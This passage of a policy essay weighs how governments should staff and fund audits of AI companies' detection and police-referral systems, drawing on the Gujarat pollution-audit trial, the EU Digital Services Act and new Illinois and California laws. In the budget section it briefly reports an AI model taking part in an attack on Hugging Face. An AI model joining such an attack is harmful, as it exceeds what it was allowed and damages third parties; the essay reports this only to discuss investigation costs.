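The researchers scored each industry as low, medium or high on several features, using rough measures. For instance, they judged how uncertain an industry's risks were by the length of its technical standards and the share still in draft, and public concern by the number of Google News results. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to check, the evidence was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

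Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it deals with severe or poorly understood risks, needs costly checks or exposes sensitive information, a public body should do it or appoint the auditor.
2. Find out who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them up efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
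3. Match an auditor to each part of the work: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it.

For advanced AI, they conclude that governments should be directly involved in model evaluations that involve critical risks and grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, and run standard black-box tests.

An audit of police referrals fits this scheme awkwardly. It is mainly a governance audit, which Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms, partly because such audits seldom involve information that would harm the public if it leaked. But an auditor of referrals reads conversations about suicide and violence. The study excludes product audits, so it doesn't cover this case. Its first step suggests that government staff, or a firm the government appoints, should read the case files. A firm hired by the company could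 still check staffing rosters or the security of the logs.

The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't assess how well the audits work. It assumes that auditing is effective when the auditor suits the industry. It classes aviation as having heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own engineers handled most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX.

### The estimate of hundreds of staff

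Stein and colleagues also estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of government staff who audit each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Industry | Government audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
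|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The authors call these figures rough, and the details support that description. The nuclear estimate comes from dividing 36 people by a market worth only about half a billion dollars. The accounting figure counts two officials at the US securities regulator but leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit with several hundred staff that inspects accounting firms.

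Revenue is also a poor guide to how much audit work there is. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 auditors, even if the number of companies and review queues stayed the same. The estimate supports the claim that governments need more than a handful of people better than it supports any particular number.

### The argument for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue for a market of private auditors, including nonprofits. They want to keep companies from "grading their own homework" and to avoid relying completely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Governments would still have a large role. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would hold the auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

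Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. Staff would also have to wait before moving from an auditor to an AI company, or the reverse. The researchers want urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

Like Stein and colleagues' proposal, this one combines private auditors with public oversight. The two differ most over sensitive tests of models, which Stein and colleagues would give to public bodies or to auditors those bodies appoint. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work from such a market. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

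In accounting, two decades of supervision have not made company-paid audits reliably thorough. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved the accounts. Companies still pay their auditors, and the PCAOB inspects a selection of the audits. In 46% of those it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false.

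### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories chose and paid their auditors. The fee was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

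Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample contained 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the researchers randomly placed the others in a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 in the old system.
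- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of the pollution readings wrongly showed a factory within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

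About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than those in the old one. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The changes also support one another. A higher fee alone would still let factories pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment without back-checks would still allow bribes. The pollution result matters most for AI policy because it shows that better audits can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports.

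A regulator could copy most of this design. It would assign a firm to each AI company, collect the fees into a central fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of the work. If the first team reread 400 closed cases, the second would reread 80 of them without seeing the first team's verdicts.

The bonus is harder to copy because two good threat assessors may disagree about a conversation, whereas a pollution reading has a fairly objective right answer. If the regulator paid auditors to match the second team's decisions, the auditors might start guessing what that team would decide. It would be safer to tie pay to facts, such as whether the auditor opened every file in the sample and copied the times from the log correctly.

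### How rewards for finding faults can backfire

A regulator could instead pay auditors for every failure they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong. Auditors in the model choose between good methods, which cost more, and poor ones that detect nothing. AI companies see the choice and then decide how safely to behave.

If good auditors persuade companies to behave safely, the auditors find few failures and earn few rewards, so they have no reason to keep paying for good methods. Bova recommends paying auditors unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Under this rule, a referral auditor would earn the full fee for a clean report unless a back-check exposed a serious case the auditor had missed.

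The arrangement works only if the government has enough skilled staff to find such misses. The benefit in the model is also smaller with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than with 50. The result is theoretical, but like the evidence from Gujarat, it supports checking auditors' accuracy.

### Company-paid audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. Each company chooses its own auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it related services in the 12 months before the audit and cannot sell it any in the 12 months after. No firm may audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result.

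The first round of reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, although failing a single obligation is enough to get one. Companies also had to publish a response to the auditors' recommendations, which gives the Commission a list of promised fixes to check.

The reports had weaknesses too. The Digital Services Act doesn't precisely define words such as "timely" and "diligent", so auditors often tested a company against definitions it had supplied. An auditor of referrals would face the same problem with "imminent". Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the ones people most wanted to know about.

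The Commission also relies on investigations by its own staff. After one that lasted two years, it fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the law. Europe appears to have no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks, so it is hard to say how often company-paid auditors miss a failure. OpenAI's first audit of ChatGPT's search function is probably due in late 2027.

### New audit laws in Illinois and California

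Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to undergo such audits. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's safety law and its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

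Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer still selects the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois also requires expertise in frontier AI safety, which few accounting firms have. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist.

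California is trying to build the profession first. Its two new laws are SB 813 and AB 1405, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risk, though no company has to hire one. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the findings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

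An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI commission and required the state to write minimum standards. Legislators removed both provisions in August, which BSA, a software industry group, welcomed. The state will therefore decide who is competent to audit but will not set the minimum standards that companies must meet.

AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains only the restriction during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

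*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and auditor standards. The company also asked Congress for common protocols on independent assessment. AI companies know a good deal about what an auditor would need, but they should not make the final decision on who qualifies.

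### The skills an audit team needs

A team that audits detection and referral needs people with quite different backgrounds:

- A machine-learning engineer reads the classifiers' change history and tests other cut-offs.
- A statistician draws the samples and calculates how far the results apply to other cases.
- A threat assessor judges whether a closed case deserved a referral.
- A content reviewer knows how people work through a queue of disturbing messages, including the shortcuts they take when they fall behind.
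- A security specialist checks that the logs are complete and protects the conversations the team reads.
- An investigator interviews staff and compares their accounts with messages from the time.
- A lawyer drafts demands for evidence and deals with privacy and confidentiality claims.

Machine-learning engineers are expensive, but threat assessors may be harder to find because so few people do the job. Most of them work for police forces, schools, universities or large employers. If each of 400 closed cases takes 45 minutes to reread, one assessor needs 300 hours, or eight weeks. A second opinion on every case would take another eight weeks of an assessor's time.

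The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators who said the material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. An audit body would need to provide counselling and limit the hours staff spend reading violent conversations.

### A worked staffing example

In this invented example, a national regulator oversees eight AI companies and audits each one once a year. A team of six people spends 12 weeks on each audit:

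8 × 6 × 12 = 576 person-weeks

If an employee works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, the audits need about 13 full-time staff (576/44). The regulator also assigns two permanent supervisors to each company to follow up on findings and watch for changes between audits. They add 16 people, for a total of about 29.

The example omits managers, lawyers, software developers and people to handle complaints. It also assumes there are no serious incidents. If two incidents a year each occupied five investigators for 20 weeks, they would add 200 person-weeks of work, or between four and five staff. If the regulator then needed one manager or support worker for every four people, it would have about 42 staff in total. Assuming each costs C$200,000 a year, including offices and equipment, the annual total would be C$8.4 million.

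This is far below the hundreds that Stein and colleagues suggest, mainly because it leaves out intensive tests of AI models. In a second estimate, they listed the tasks in an AI audit and how many people each would need in one to three years if the risks proved serious. The documentary parts of a governance audit would take 5 to 38 person-weeks, less than the 72 in the example.

Model testing takes far more people. The list includes four types of intensive test, such as having experts try to extract help with biological weapons, and each needs 10 to 100 people for a month. Testing one model from each of the eight companies in all four ways would take 320 to 3,200 person-months, or about 32 to 315 full-time staff working 44 weeks a year. A regulator can therefore be fairly small if it checks only detection and referral, but not if it also tests frontier models for catastrophic risks.

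### Current staff and budgets

Public figures for existing bodies are patchy, and most date from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No official headcount in its 2025 briefing note | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably a few dozen (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) |
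| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | About €46.5 million at its launch (2024) |
| Ofcom's online safety work | About 460 (2024) | More than £70 million (2025–26) |
| New York's AI office | Opens in 2027 | Fees from large developers |
| Illinois's emergency agency | No separate AI headcount published | May charge large developers from 2027 |
| California's agencies | No separate AI headcount published | State budget, plus auditors' registration fees by 2029 |

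These numbers measure different things. Ofcom's staff regulate a huge range of websites and apps, the EU AI Office also promotes the use of AI, and the British institute spends much of its money on research. The American centre has probably grown since the government began reviewing models before release.

Canada's C$50 million is C$10 million a year, and the 42 people in the invented example would use up 84% of that. The institute has already committed money to research grants and to 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfakes and safe robots, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's briefing note. Regular audits of companies like OpenAI would need new money.

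The budget also has to cover computing. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A regulator with no computing budget might have to accept similar free credits from a company it was investigating.

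### Pay, secondments and conflicts of interest

The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay. Governments are unlikely to match the companies, but they can narrow the gap by letting auditing agencies set salaries outside the ordinary government scale, as the US does for some bank regulators. They can also offer fixed terms of two or three years to engineers who want some time in public service.

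A regulator can get rare skills more quickly through secondments, in which another employer lends it staff. A police force could lend a threat assessor, and a university could lend a statistician. Borrowing staff from AI companies is riskier. An OpenAI engineer could not credibly audit OpenAI, and Anthropic would have good reason to object if the same engineer read its files. The engineer could help write test software or train auditors without seeing any company's records.

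Permanent staff have conflicts of interest too, especially if they hope to work for an AI company later. The field is small, as the job moves of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie report show. A one-year ban on joining an AI company after leaving the regulator would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but a long ban would put off some of the best candidates. The regulator could apply the ban only to people who had led an audit or decided its findings.

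Auditors should also declare any shares in AI companies, close relationships with the companies' employees, and grants from people with large stakes in the companies. The regulator can then move an auditor with a conflict to a different case. But a regulator with only one machine-learning engineer has nobody to replace that engineer with.

### Industry levies

A regulator could recover its costs through a levy on AI companies. Illinois may charge large developers a proportional share of its administrative costs. In the example with 42 staff, splitting the cost equally among eight companies would come to about C$1 million each, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a lot for a small Canadian firm. Charging by revenue or number of users would be fairer.

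Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges large platforms for supervising them but caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however much work it causes. Such a cap would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI companies, several of which have lost billions of dollars while gaining hundreds of millions of users. Ofcom bases its fees on revenue instead and exempts companies with less than £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue.

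Companies may also challenge the fee in court. Meta and TikTok persuaded an EU court in September 2025 to annul the decisions setting their first fees, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its calculation method. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error. Canada could reduce this risk by putting the basic formula in Bill C-34 instead of leaving it entirely to cabinet.

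A levy shouldn't depend on the number of violations. If the regulator kept the fines it imposed, companies could argue that it was punishing them to fund itself.

### Independence from ministers

All four government AI bodies in the table are part of larger departments that also want AI to succeed. The Canadian institute belongs to the industry department, the British one to the technology department, the American one to the Department of Commerce, and the EU AI Office to the European Commission. A report criticizing a major investor could therefore embarrass the minister responsible for the people who wrote it.

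Governments can also change such bodies' work quickly and without a new law, as Britain and the United States both did in 2025. In February, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more attention to crime and national security. In June, the Trump administration gave the American institute its present name and a new task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

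Ofcom has more protection because its powers come from an Act of Parliament. It can open an investigation without asking a minister, though ministers appoint its chair and can set priorities for it. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission, whose members would have fixed terms, would have similar protection.

An independent regulator that answers to nobody could audit the wrong things for years, or overstate the danger to protect itself. Parliament can question the regulator's leaders in public and have an outside body review its work, without telling the regulator what to find at a particular company.

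### An institute and a regulator

A government can split these people between organisations. An AI safety institute can develop tests, study new models and train auditors, while a regulator demands records, questions staff and decides whether a company has broken the law.

Separating testing from enforcement helps the institute keep companies' cooperation. Developers let the British institute test unreleased models partly because it can't fine them. If its researchers began collecting evidence for prosecutions, companies would probably show them less. The Canadian institute also has a research agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which would make it awkward for the institute to judge Cohere's conduct.

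To test referrals, the institute could write the scripted conversations and estimate how many a good system should catch. The regulator's inspectors would run them through the live product and trace each one through the company's records. The regulator's threat assessors would judge the referral decisions, because they would have legal authority to read the files.

The two bodies would need a written agreement on who does what. Otherwise each could assume that the other had checked whether the classifier covered every product, as TD Bank's staff apparently assumed about its transactions. The regulator also needs a few engineers of its own who can tell whether the institute's test was any good. Without them, it will struggle to defend the result when a company challenges it.

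### Sharing work between countries

Many countries will want to audit the same few companies. If five regulators each carried out the hypothetical programme of eight audits, they would spend a total of 2,880 person-weeks a year, and OpenAI would have to explain the same classifier five times.

The countries could share the technical part instead. One joint team of six might spend eight weeks at each company testing classifiers, logs and cut-offs. Each country's team of six would then spend four weeks on referrals to its police, using cases from its own users. This would cut the total by more than half, to 1,344 person-weeks.

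Governments already have some practice at sharing this work. The Canadian institute belongs to an international network with counterparts in nine other jurisdictions, and has contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint multilingual tests of AI models. It also signed a C$1 million research partnership with the British institute in July 2025. Regulators with legal powers can go further and investigate companies together, as the Canadian and British privacy commissioners did after a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. They published their findings in June 2025.

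Users' conversations are harder to share than test results. Canadian law might let the regulator read a Canadian user's file but not send it to London or Washington. The countries could exchange scripts, error rates and descriptions of faults without sharing the conversations. They would also need to count cases and referrals the same way.

No country should depend completely on another's audit. Other countries' aviation authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They could act because they had their own legal powers and enough specialists to form their own view.
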